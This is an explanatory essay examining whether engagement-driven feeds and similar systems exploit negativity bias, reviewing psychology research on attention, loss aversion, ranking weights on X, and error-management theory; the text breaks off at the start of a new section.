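# Negativity bias and how systems that compete for attention exploit it

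## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Negativity bias is the tendency of a negative event to affect a person's attention, judgement or behaviour more than a positive event of equal strength. Psychologists have looked for it in how people form impressions of strangers, what they remember, and how they weigh a possible loss against a possible gain. A further claim is that attention-driven systems exploit this bias. An attention-driven system is any system that gains by capturing attention, such as an ad-funded feed, a news site, or a chatbot whose makers tune it for long sessions. This can happen without anyone intending to upset people, because a system that keeps whatever holds attention will keep a lot of upsetting material if such material holds attention well.

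### One angry reply

Suppose a woman scrolling through her feed sees a post that calls everyone who votes as she does an idiot. She feels worse and writes a furious reply. The platform records a success because the reply is engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. Michael Bernstein, senior author of a Stanford-led study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), discusses this problem in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). He argues that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more.

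The phrase "negative reward signal" could refer to three things in or near this scene, and they do not even have the same sign.

One is the aversive signal in the woman herself. Neuroscientists have traced something like it in animals. *Electrical Stimulation of the Primate Lateral Habenula Suppresses Saccadic Eye Movement* summarises earlier work on the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. Its neurons become less active at rewards and more active at unpleasant events, at cues that predict them and when an expected reward fails to arrive. When more active, they inhibit dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *The role of the habenula in drug addiction* describes monkeys that had learned to expect juice after a cue such as a flash of light. When the juice did not come, their dopamine fell, a change the paper likens to disappointment. A dull feed might disappoint in this way, whereas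 an insult is closer to harm. Applying the monkey findings to an insulted reader is an analogy, and studies of feeds rely on what people say they feel and on what they do.

Another is the "dislike" or "not interested" that a user can send to a ranking system. X released more of its ranking code in August 2026, including the weights it gives to different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to Social Media Today, which relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, a like is worth 0.5 points, a reply about 5, and a "not interested" −43. These weights apply to predicted actions. Suppose the system predicts a 10 per cent chance that the woman will reply and a 1 per cent chance that she will press "not interested". If it multiplies each weight by the chance, the post gains 0.5 points for the reply and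 loses 0.43 for the button, a net gain of 0.07. The penalty is large, but its effect depends on how likely she is to press the button. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often make little use of such controls.

The phrase also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by scoring what it does. There, a negative reward is a penalty that makes the scored behaviour less likely. If a company trained a recommender by rewarding it for replies, the woman's furious reply would count as a positive reward.

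From here on, "negative reward signal" means only the signal in a person that something is harmful or threatening.

### Feelings, behaviour and wishes

Valence is whether something feels good or bad. Arousal is how strongly it activates a person, whatever its valence. A post announcing that an elderly neighbour has died peacefully has negative valence and low arousal. It saddens the reader, who may then put the phone down. An insult that angers the reader is also negative, but anger is high in arousal, as is joy at a last-minute goal. If angry posts draw replies and sad ones do not, negativity cannot be the whole explanation. A study that pools anger with sadness would miss this difference. In their audit of Twitter's ranking, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users about anger, sadness, anxiety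 and happiness separately for each tweet.

Attention means noticing something and keeping one's mind on it, and engagement is the part of attention that leaves a countable record. If someone looks at a photograph of a burnt-out house for ten seconds and scrolls on without liking or sharing it, a platform records that attention only if it measures viewing time. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, measured viewing time separately from likes and shares. They gave 628 Americans a mock feed of 120 posts, timed how long each post stayed in view, and let participants click to like or share it. Other people had rated the posts for qualities such as how provocative, surprising, informative or true they seemed. For each standard deviation (SD, a unit of spread) by which a post was more sensational, participants looked at it about 4 per cent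 longer, but their odds of liking or sharing it were about 20 per cent lower for a given viewing time. The study shows that viewing time and sharing can move in opposite directions, but it does not test negativity bias, because a sensational post need not be negative. The likes and shares were also hypothetical.

Researchers define "engagement" differently. Lin and colleagues count only likes and shares. Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote after a workshop with people from seven large platforms, include viewing time but treat return visits separately as "retention". A broad definition that includes all of these suits a claim about everything a system gains from attention, but the parts can conflict, since an insult might prompt a reply today and lose the platform a visit next week.

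Revealed preference is what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A man might read a long thread about a stranger's public humiliation and wish afterwards that he had never started. Because he spent as long on it as someone who enjoyed it, a system that relies on behaviour will treat him as wanting more, though he would say no if asked. Platforms know about this gap. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, writing in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

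Users also think they notice the gap. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adult social media users, reasoned that an engagement-maximising feed promotes provocative posts even when people would truly prefer to see something else. This is good evidence of what they believe about feeds, but weaker evidence of how feeds work. Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because people may name what they would like to be seen reading.

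Engagement-based ranking orders content by how much engagement a system predicts it will get. Milli and colleagues note that in April 2023 Twitter's version predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A reverse-chronological feed puts the newest posts first, usually from the accounts a user follows, and most experiments use it as the baseline. Amplification means showing a kind of content more often than a stated baseline feed would. It has to be measured against a baseline because a person who follows thirty angry columnists will get an angry feed under almost any ranking. Out-group hostility is expressed dislike of a rival group, usually the opposing political side, as in the post about idiot voters. Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. Many studies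 report effect sizes in standard deviations (SDs), and researchers usually call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

### What "exploit" means without intent

In this claim, a system "exploits" a response when it gains by triggering that response, whether or not the person benefits. The word does not imply that the people running the system are acting badly. For example, an ad-funded local news site that warns of a flood gains from its readers' alarm, and the readers gain too. The site still exploits their alarm if it would earn just as much from a false warning, because its income then depends on the alarm rather than on whether the warning helps.

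Even a well-meaning system can do harm this way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. In the paper's mathematical model of this idea, each item in a feed has one value for a user's impulsive self and another for their reflective self. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. The reflective self gets to choose whether to leave only if the item does not appeal to the impulsive self.

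If a share *p* of the items appeals to the impulsive self, then once the reflective self has had enough, the user will go through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before leaving. That is one unwanted item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. A platform that records only behaviour will register only a longer session. Even though the platform in the model aims only at the user's welfare, it makes the user worse off when it treats session length as a measure of welfare and picks content to increase it.

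The model shows that exploitation can happen without greed or malice. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, and it isn't specific to bad feelings, since a string of puppy videos could appeal to the impulsive self just as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that some content is more like salad, in that people consume more of it and are glad they did.

So a rise in engagement can be read either way. Milli and colleagues point out that an angry feed may only reflect the accounts a user chose to follow. Comparing the feed with a reverse-chronological baseline accounts for that, but the user may still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them. The researchers therefore also asked the 806 participants in their audit, tweet by tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like that one.

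### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim that attention-driven systems exploit negativity bias needs five premises, and each of them could turn out to be false.

1. Bad things take attention more readily than equally strong good ones. The difficulty lies in "equally strong". Ten dollars lost and ten dollars found match in money, but no particular compliment is the obvious match for an insult, and an experimenter who pairs a savage insult with mild praise has tested strength and not valence. The premise fails if people attend equally to good and bad things once researchers have matched them for intensity and arousal. It shrinks if the difference appears only in some people or some settings.

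2. The negative response is cheaper to trigger. "Cheaper" means that whoever makes the message needs less of something: fewer words, less skill, less money, less knowledge of the reader. Suppose pleasant messages of the same length and cost, written with as little knowledge of the reader, moved people just as reliably. Then there would be no discount. Quick habituation would count against the premise too, because an alarm that people shrug off the tenth time is cheap only at first.

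3. The attention appears as engagement that the system counts. People might stare at bad news and then neither click, reply nor share, or it might drive them off the site. Either pattern, if it were general, would break the argument here. A strong test varies the wording of a single headline at random and compares click-through rates, since the story and the outlet then stay the same and chance decides which readers see which version.

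4. A system that maximises engagement therefore selects and encourages negative content. Selection concerns the ranking of posts that already exist. Encouragement concerns the people who write them, and who can see which ones do well. Evidence against selection would be an engagement-ranked feed that is no more negative than the same user's reverse-chronological feed; evidence against encouragement would be writers whose tone stays the same whatever their audience rewards. "Maximises" needs care as well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's overall targets, such as revenue or daily users, from the targets of a team over six to twelve months, from the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, and from the predictions inside the ranking formula. A company can pursue engagement at one of these levels and something else at another. Most large platforms also give weight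 to scores for the quality of a post, so a calm feed on a real platform would not prove that a pure engagement-maximiser would be calm.

5. The system exploits negative responses more than it exploits positive ones. This is a comparison, and no amount of evidence about anger alone can support it. It fails if the same feeds amplify joy, pride and affection to the same degree, or if chatbot makers gain more from flattery than from alarm. There was a respectable reason to expect something of the kind. Platforms test ranking changes for their effect on whether users come back, and pleasant feelings plausibly bring people back. On that reasoning Milli and colleagues predicted, before they collected any data, that readers would feel happier and less angry after tweets from the engagement-based timeline.

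Each of these premises can fail separately, with different consequences. People might reply to insults out of loyalty to their own side, rather than because bad things hold their attention more than good ones. Engagement-based ranking would then still select hostile posts, but negativity bias would be the wrong explanation. The effort or money needed to trigger a response matters most for people and programs that produce content, and much less for a feed that chooses among posts its users have already written without pay. If only the comparison with positive responses were wrong, the systems would be exploiting strong feelings of any kind, and a remedy aimed only at negative content would not address the exploitation of positive feelings.

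## Whether bad things hold attention more than good ones

The usual sources on negativity bias are two long reviews from 2001, Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* and Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues' *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. Together they cover relationships, illness, money, smells, first impressions and the behaviour of rats. Rozin and Royzman discuss attention for about a page and describe the research on it as a small literature. People who cite the reviews to show that bad news holds attention are therefore often relying on evidence about something else, such as how long a misfortune hurts. The direct evidence on attention is more mixed.

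### Four kinds of negativity bias

Rozin and Royzman divide the bias into four components.

Negative potency means that a bad event feels stronger than a good event of the same objective size. In American presidential elections, for example, the incumbent's party lost votes because of economic downturns but gained virtually none from upturns.

Steeper negative gradients mean that dread grows faster than anticipation as an event approaches. In a 1948 experiment, J. S. Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had been shocked. The pull away from the shock increased more sharply as the rats got closer. Rozin and Royzman, with a colleague, found something similar in people, who rated a day containing one good and one bad event more negatively when it was tomorrow than when it was a month away.

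Negativity dominance is the tendency for a mixture of good and bad to seem worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose a man finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. If both happen on the same day, they should cancel out. If he calls it a bad day, the loss has dominated. The greater pain of losing money can't explain this, because the extra $50 already makes up for it. Rozin and Royzman think dominance is the most robust component of negativity bias. Their best-known illustration is that a cockroach ruins a meal by touching it, but no delicious food could make a plate of cockroaches appetizing.

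Negative differentiation means that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. They have a richer vocabulary for unpleasant qualities than for pleasant ones, and they name more negative emotions than positive ones.

Potency is the component closest to the premise that bad things take attention more readily. Dominance might matter to someone who reads ten friendly replies and one cruel one, but it describes how she judged the whole thread, not where she looked. Rozin and Royzman treat attention as a separate question. They ask whether bad things attract more of it simply because they feel stronger, or whether something else also contributes.

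### How far "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" reaches

In "Bad Is Stronger Than Good", Baumeister and colleagues argue that bad things produce larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good things of the same type, and they report finding hardly any exceptions. In one diary study they reviewed, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on it. In another, bad events affected both good and bad moods, while good events affected only good moods.

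They explain that they thought the topic was too wide for a systematic search, so they emailed the members of a society of personality and social psychologists and started from the roughly 100 replies. They also cared more about agreement across many fields than about the quality of the evidence in each. This is a reasonable way to show that an effect appears in many places, but it can't show how often the effect fails to appear, because a psychologist who once found a striking asymmetry is more likely to reply than one who found nothing.

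The literature the reviewers searched was itself weighted toward bad things. They cite a count of more than 17,000 psychology articles in which 69 per cent of the subjects were negative and 31 per cent positive. Their explanation is that psychologists, working in a young science with weak instruments, studied the strongest effects they could find, and those were bad ones. But the same imbalance gave the reviewers many more chances to find a powerful bad effect than a powerful good one.

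Rozin and Royzman are more cautious, calling the bias "far from universal" and acknowledging a book of evidence for the opposite tendency. Even Baumeister and colleagues do not say that bad outweighs good overall, because many good events can outweigh a single bad one. Similarly, if a user sees thirty pleasant posts for every nasty one, the nasty post may get more attention than any other single post, while the pleasant posts together get most of the user's attention.

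### What would count as an equally strong good thing

A well-known study compared lottery winners with people who had been paralysed in accidents. About a year later, the winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were less happy. Baumeister and colleagues present this as evidence that people adapt to good fortune faster than to bad, but concede that nobody can say whether winning a lottery is as big an event as losing the use of one's legs. Without knowing that, we can conclude only that paralysis is worse than a lottery win is good, which is unsurprising.

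People may feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same dollar amount. Suppose losing $100 hurts as much as gaining $150 pleases. If people also pay more attention to a $100 loss than to a $100 gain, the stronger feeling could account for all of the extra attention. To test whether badness itself attracts attention, an experimenter would have to compare the $100 loss with the $150 gain.

The only practical way to match a bad post with a good one is to ask people how intense and how arousing they find each. Studies of posts and headlines can therefore test only the stricter version of the premise, that bad things hold attention more than good things that feel equally strong. Even if that version is false, a platform will gain from bad posts if the bad things people write tend to be more intense than the good things. But the reason would then be intensity, and a good post that was intense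 enough would work as well.

Rozin and Royzman list several ways to avoid the matching problem, but these have their own weaknesses. One is to find a bad trait that predicts some outcome when its opposite does not. They cite a study of 238 patients with advanced cancer, in which pessimism predicted earlier death among patients aged 30 to 59 and optimism did not predict survival at any age. But one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two differ very little, so showing that pessimism matters more requires a direct test of one against the other. Another strategy is to point out that some bad things have no good counterpart. A cockroach can ruin a meal, for example, but nothing can improve one to the same degree, and psychologists have no word for the opposite of trauma. Rozin and Royzman admit that this argument is logically weaker, though often persuasive.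 It suggests that bad things reach greater extremes than good things, not that a bad thing outweighs a good thing of the same strength.

### Reaction times and brain potentials

Most laboratory tests of attention measure small delays. In a Stroop task, a participant sees a word in coloured ink and names the colour as fast as possible. The word's meaning is irrelevant to the task, so if people name the colour more slowly for "selfish" than for "tolerant", the experimenter infers that the negative word drew some attention away from the task.

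Felicia Pratto and Oliver John ran this experiment in 1991, and Rozin and Royzman single it out because it controlled for strength. Participants took longer to name the colours of undesirable traits than of desirable ones, even when Pratto and John controlled for how extreme the words were and how common good and bad traits are. Participants also recalled more of the undesirable words afterwards, though nobody had asked them to remember any. However, the effect did not appear with good and bad words that did not describe people. Later experimenters repeated the finding with words shown where participants were already looking, but not with words elsewhere on the screen. An unfavourable word about a person may therefore hold a reader's attention for a fraction of a second but not draw it from elsewhere on the page.

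In visual search experiments, participants look for the odd one out. In 1988, Christine and Ranald Hansen reported that people found an angry face in a crowd of happy ones faster than a happy face in a crowd of angry ones. Adding more faces to the crowd slowed the search for the happy face but hardly affected the search for the angry one, as if it "popped out". The study has not held up well, although Rozin and Royzman called it thorough and excellent. In 1996, Dean Purcell and colleagues reported that turning the photographs into stark black and white had left dark patches on the angry faces, and that the advantage vanished once they removed the patches.

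The dot-probe task comes closer to what happens when someone glances at a page. Two words or pictures, one threatening and one neutral, appear briefly side by side. Both disappear, a dot replaces one of them, and the participant presses a key to show where the dot is. A faster response when the dot replaces the threat implies that the participant was already attending to that side.

The main synthesis of such work, Bar-Haim, Lamy and colleagues' *Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (2007), combined 172 studies with 2,263 anxious and 1,768 non-anxious participants. Anxious people showed a bias towards threat of 0.45 SD, close to a medium effect. The bias was about the same size in people with different clinical disorders, in anxious people without a diagnosis, and in children and adults. Bar-Haim and colleagues found no bias in the non-anxious participants.

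This counts against the premise that bad things hold people's attention more than good ones, but doesn't refute it, because nearly all of these tasks compared threats with neutral material rather than with something good, and threats are only one kind of bad thing. A reader can be indifferent to the word "cancer" on a laboratory screen and still stop at an insult to her own family. Still, it means we can learn little about everyone else from a result in an anxious sample.

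Even the result for anxious people depends partly on the task. Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019) note that 70 of the within-group comparisons in the 2007 evidence came from Stroop tasks, 35 from dot-probe tasks and 7 from a third method. Only 337 clinically anxious people had contributed dot-probe data. They then examined patients' pre-treatment scores from trials of a treatment meant to train anxious patients' attention away from threat, and found no evidence of a dot-probe bias towards threat in clinical anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Either the bias is smaller than it seemed, or the two tasks measure different things, since someone can be slow to let go of a threatening word without having turned towards it any faster.

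Good things attract attention too. A 2016 meta-analysis by Eva Pool and colleagues combined 243 studies of more than 9,000 healthy people and compared attention to positive and neutral pictures and words. Positive material drew more attention, by about 0.26 standard deviations. The difference depended on how arousing the material was, and it was larger when the material related to something the participant wanted at the time, such as food for someone who was hungry. It was also larger in tasks that measure the earliest moments of attention, which suggests that pleasant things, like threats, can draw attention before people reflect on them.

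Pool's 0.26 can't safely be compared with the zero for non-anxious people in the 2007 analysis to show that good things draw more attention than bad ones. The two analyses used different stimuli and different mixtures of tasks, and few of the underlying studies matched good and bad items with each other. The analyses do show that testing the premise requires measuring attention to good things as well as to threats.

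Recordings of brain activity give the premise better support. Ito, Larsen and colleagues showed people positive, negative and neutral pictures and measured the late positive potential, a change in voltage at the scalp that follows a picture and is larger when the picture matters more to the viewer. Positive and negative pictures both produced a larger response than neutral ones, and negative pictures produced the largest. The positive and negative pictures were equally extreme, arousing and frequent, as a test of the premise requires. However, a larger brain response doesn't show that someone would decide to keep reading, and viewers in this kind of experiment have nothing else to look at.

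### Bodily reactions to the news

Soroka, Fournier and Nir's *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019) reports the largest test with realistic material. They showed video news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates arousal, and heart rate variability, which they used as a measure of attention. Coders had scored each story for negativity second by second. On average, both measures were higher when the news was more negative.

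The average effect on arousal was small, and other researchers got the same result when they reran the analysis. In the first second of a clip, a story that was 1 SD more negative went with a change in skin conductance 0.042 SD greater, and the effect faded as the clip went on. The whole statistical model, including time and the order of the stories, accounted for about half a per cent of the variation. A low figure is to be expected because skin conductance is noisy from one second to the next, but the effect is still a slight tendency and not a reflex that governs how people watch the news.

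People also differed a great deal. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), roughly two in five participants showed either no bias or a bias towards positive news. Political outlook does not seem to explain the difference. Soroka and colleagues later tested whether conservatives react more strongly to negative news, and the University of Michigan's *Political divide?* reports that they instead found variation across the political spectrum. Some of the variation may be measurement error, because a few minutes of noisy readings give only a rough estimate of each person's bias, and such estimates would vary even if everyone were alike. Still, Soroka and colleagues concluded from the variation that there is also a large audience for positive news, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive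 content*.

Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), a team in Amsterdam, tried to repeat the result in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*. They showed 97 people four of the original clips: a town in Peru burning down, a food shortage in Niger, zoo gorillas being set free, and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. The effect on skin conductance was 0.019, less than half the original, and was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.019 to 0.056, includes both zero and the original estimate.

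FORRT's online atlas of replications lists *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* as successfully replicated. Dubèl and colleagues are more careful in places, calling the evidence "suggestive" and conceding that some readers will see a failed replication. Their case for agreement rests partly on pooling the two datasets, which gives a clear effect of 0.039, but about 94 per cent of the pooled observations come from the original study. They also tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore. It was when they set wide limits, but with very narrow limits the test could not rule out a meaningful effect. They took this second result to mean that the effect differs from zero, but failing to show that an effect is negligible does not show that it exists. The fair reading is that a study of this size could not settle whether the original finding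 replicates. The original results were also uneven, with a significant effect in nine of the 17 countries.

The Amsterdam study is more informative about what the viewers felt. They rated each clip on a nine-point scale from very positive to very negative, and the bad clips averaged 7.55 and the good ones 2.66. Both averages are about equally far from the midpoint of 5, so the clips were fairly well matched for how good or bad they felt. But viewers rated the good clips as more arousing, at 6.45 compared with 4.76 on another nine-point scale. Across the clips, reported arousal had almost no correlation with the skin measurements. Whether the bad clips stirred viewers more therefore depends on which measure of arousal one trusts. The clearest physical difference was in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown, which was more active during the bad clips.

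Dubèl and colleagues also left out heart rate measurements to keep the session under an hour, so they tested only the part of the original finding about arousal. The part about attention, which matters more here, still rests on the study by Soroka and colleagues.

### Losses that weigh more and losses that people notice more

Writers on negativity bias often cite loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight in a decision than a gain of the same size. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will turn down a coin toss that could lose her $10 unless it could win her more than $20. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this asymmetry into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In the related endowment effect, people demand much more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Rozin and Royzman call this effect perhaps the purest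 case of loss aversion, but add that loss aversion does not always occur.

A person can reject a coin toss instantly from habit, or accept it after considering the possible loss for a full minute, so her choice doesn't reveal how much attention she paid to the loss. Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman separated attention from choice in a review of decision experiments with gains and losses of equal size, and argued for a theory they call loss attention. *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* summarises the theory as the claim that losses attract more on-task attention than equivalent gains, even when the two do not differ in subjective value. The signs of this are physical arousal, slower responses and better performance. For example, a man might accept even bets about half the time, as someone with no loss aversion would, but take longer and choose more carefully when he could lose money as well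 as win it.

If Yechiam and Hochman are right, doubts about loss aversion don't weaken the premise that bad things hold attention more than good ones, and evidence for loss aversion adds little support. Their finding is also narrow, because the extra attention goes to the task in which the person might lose something. A reader who might lose her savings would probably read an article about her bank carefully, but it doesn't follow that she would linger over a story about a stranger's bad day, where she has nothing at stake.

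### Where good things have the advantage

John Cacioppo and his colleagues proposed that whether good or bad things affect people more depends on how strong those things are. In their model, people in a neutral setting lean slightly towards approaching things, a tendency called the positivity offset. As things get stronger, the urge to avoid bad ones grows faster than the urge to approach good ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the urge to approach a good thing of strength *x* is 1 + *x*, and the urge to avoid a bad thing of the same strength is 1.5*x*. At strength 1, the urge to approach is stronger, at 2 against 1.5. At strength 2, both are 3. At strength 4, the urge to avoid is stronger, at 6 against 5.

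On this view, whether bad outweighs good depends on how strong each is. Rozin and Royzman note evidence from research on first impressions that negative information dominates only when both the negative and the positive are strong. Much of what people see in a day is weak, such as a mild complaint about the trains or a photograph of somebody's lunch. Applied to attention, the model predicts that the photograph would hold it at least as well as the complaint, and that negative material would have the advantage only when it was stronger, such as a savage insult or a warning of danger. But the model describes approach and avoidance, so extending it to attention requires a further inference.

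A broader set of findings, known as the Pollyanna principle, shows that people use positive words more often than negative ones, report more good experiences than bad, and tend to see the world favourably. Margaret Matlin and David Stang collected such findings in a 1978 book. The findings are compatible with negativity bias, since a person can expect good things most of the time and still react sharply to the occasional bad one. But they do limit it, because people who always preferred to dwell on the bad would be unlikely to speak and remember in mostly positive terms. Age may also matter. Some studies of older adults find a preference for positive information, though others find the usual negative one.

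Rozin and Royzman report that a rat can learn to avoid a sweet taste after one bout of nausea, whereas experimenters who spent months trying to make animals like bitter or burning tastes mostly failed. People can develop a phobia of dogs after one attack, but no one has documented an equally quick way to develop a lasting love of them.

Experiments with small rewards point the other way. Researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between options that pay off with different probabilities, and then fit a simple rule to their choices. After each outcome, the person's expectation *V* moves towards the reward *r* by a fraction α, called the learning rate:

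*V*(new) = *V*(old) + α × (*r* − *V*(old))

Stefano Palminteri and Maël Lebreton reviewed this research in 2022 and concluded that people typically learn more from outcomes that are better than they expected than from disappointments. The learning rate, α, is therefore usually lower after disappointments, which is the opposite of what we would see if bad outcomes taught more than good ones.

This difference in learning rates can produce lasting optimism. Suppose a machine pays either $1 or nothing with equal chance, and a player's learning rate is 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a miss. His expectation, *V*, stops drifting when the upward push after a win, 0.3 × (1 − *V*), equals the downward push after a miss, 0.1 × *V*. This happens at *V* = 0.75, so he comes to expect 75 cents from a machine that pays 50 on average. The rates are made up, but any player with a higher rate after wins than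 after misses would become too hopeful.

Palminteri and Lebreton add a qualification. When experimenters also show what the rejected option would have paid, people learn more from that option's bad results than from its good ones. They give more weight to news that they chose well, whether their own option won or the other one failed. This resembles confirmation bias more than a preference for good things. There may be a parallel in politics, where people can welcome a negative story if it is about the other party's failings. A coder who labels such a story "negative" would miss how it feels to those readers.

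None of these findings measure attention directly. A player may notice a loss, feel his heart jump, and still revise his expectations very little because he blames bad luck. But the findings weaken the case for inferring attention from learning, which works only if people learn most from whatever holds their attention. They also suggest that the one-trial cases belong to a special class, in which the harm is severe and the lesson concerns poison or injury, and very little in a news feed is like that.

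### What the premise may claim

Laboratory tasks mostly measure brief attention, such as whether someone notices a word or takes a few extra milliseconds to disengage from it. Rozin and Royzman also describe attention that lasts for years, which they call a passion, and give stamp collecting, horse racing and following a sports team as examples. A football fan who has read about the same club every morning since childhood has probably given it more attention than he will give any insult. Passions develop slowly but often resist extinction, and Rozin and Royzman concede that they challenge the principle of negativity bias.

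The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that a strong bad thing that concerns the person who meets it will on average draw somewhat more immediate attention than an equally strong good thing. The best-matched evidence comes from Pratto and John's trait words and the brain potentials that Ito and colleagues recorded. The study of news in 17 countries gives weaker support. Its average difference was very small, and a large minority of viewers showed no difference or leaned the other way.

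The evidence doesn't show that non-anxious people automatically turn towards threats, that weakly negative material gets more attention than weakly positive material, or that bad things keep people's attention longer than good ones after the first moments. This last gap matters a good deal for systems that earn money from long sessions and return visits, and hour-long laboratory studies can't fill it.

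## Why a threat is cheaper to signal than a reward

Even a slight edge in attention would be worth having if it took little effort to get. A direct test would ask one writer to alarm strangers in ten words and another to delight them in ten. The evidence here is less direct, consisting of four explanations of why threats should take less effort to signal and some experiments on what people believe and what they repeat.

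### The price of a false alarm

It makes sense to set smoke detectors to go off too easily, because a false alarm over burnt toast is annoying but a missed fire can kill someone. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection made the body's defences, such as pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety, too easy to trigger for the same reason. Martie Haselton and David Buss's error management theory applies similar reasoning to beliefs. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, minds should evolve to lean towards the less harmful one.

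A short calculation shows how far they should lean. Someone hears a noise that may or may not mean danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a reaction would have prevented minus the cost of reacting. If she reacts, she wastes *F* whenever there is no danger, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she ignores the noise, her expected loss is *pM*. She does better to react when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

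*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Nesse expresses the same rule as the loss from responding divided by the loss from an unanswered danger. In his example, fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. He adds that 99 per cent of these flights will be false alarms, but that holds only if every noise that prompts flight carries a 1 per cent chance of a lion. If half of those noises carry a 1 per cent chance and the other half 21 per cent, the average is 11 per cent, and 89 per cent of flights are still false alarms.

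Suppose a false alarm means a loss of 1 and a missed threat means a loss of 100. Responding is then worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The threshold is higher for a modest opportunity, such as a rumour of ripe fruit in the next valley. If a wasted walk means a loss of 1 and finding the fruit brings a net gain of 2, the walk is worthwhile only if the probability that the rumour is true exceeds 1/3, or about 33 per cent.

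The two cases also require very different evidence. Suppose that, before any cue, the threat and the fruit each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being there, or odds of 1 to 999. The threat is worth reacting to at odds of 1 to 100, so a cue must be about 10 times likelier when the threat is real than when it isn't. The fruit is worth the walk at odds of 1 to 2, so its cue must be about 500 times likelier when there is fruit than when there isn't. A rustle that occurs half the time when a predator is near and 5 per cent of the time otherwise would justify running. A sign of fruit that appears half the time when there is fruit could appear no more than about once in a thousand times when there is none.

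A threat is easier to signal than a modest reward because a hint is enough, whereas the promise of a modest reward needs something close to proof. An anonymous message that something is wrong with the water on a street may get residents to check their taps, but one saying the water has become slightly nicer probably won't.

*An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* cites the apparent safety of drugs that block pain, coughing and other defences as evidence that bodies follow the rule, since it suggests that many of these responses were unnecessary. Nesse notes that blocking them occasionally causes disaster, such as pneumonia when doctors suppress a patient's cough too much after surgery. This evidence fits the theory well, but it concerns bodily defences rather than how people respond to headlines. Neta (2026) reviews more relevant studies, of events that people can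 interpret as either good or bad, and argues that the first interpretation is generally negative and that a positive one takes an additional mental step. However, people differ widely and consistently in which interpretation they settle on, so a vague hint won't alarm everyone.

The formula behind the error-cost explanation has no term for good or bad, so it doesn't by itself favour threats over rewards. The fruit needed strong evidence only because its benefit was small. If the benefit were 1,000 and the wasted walk still cost 1, the threshold would be about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the threshold for the threat. At the starting odds in the example, the walk would then be worth making with almost no cue. Scammers rely on something like this when they promise an inheritance to anyone who replies to an email, as do lottery companies when they advertise the jackpot. Most lottery tickets lose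 money on average, so buying one wouldn't be justified under the rule, but buyers stay interested at odds far below 1 per cent. Haselton and Buss's best-known example also involves an opportunity. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because, for ancestral men, a missed chance was worse than a rejection.

Unequal stakes therefore make threats easier to signal than rewards only where large threats are more common than large prizes. That may well have been true for most of evolutionary history, since an animal can die in a moment, and no single meal can benefit it as much as death harms it. This is much less clear in a news feed. A flood on another continent poses no danger to most people who read about it, and reading takes the same few seconds whether the news is good or bad. A reader who applied the rule sensibly would skip most alarming stories. The explanation works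 for feeds only if people also react to signs of danger when they have good reason to think they are safe.

Writers can make it harder for readers to know that they are safe by leaving out details, which takes no extra effort. Nesse notes that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of protection. With worse information, people need more false alarms to stay equally protected. A headline about "a popular painkiller" could worry anyone who takes one, though naming the drug would reassure most of them.

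### Believing a warning more readily than a tip

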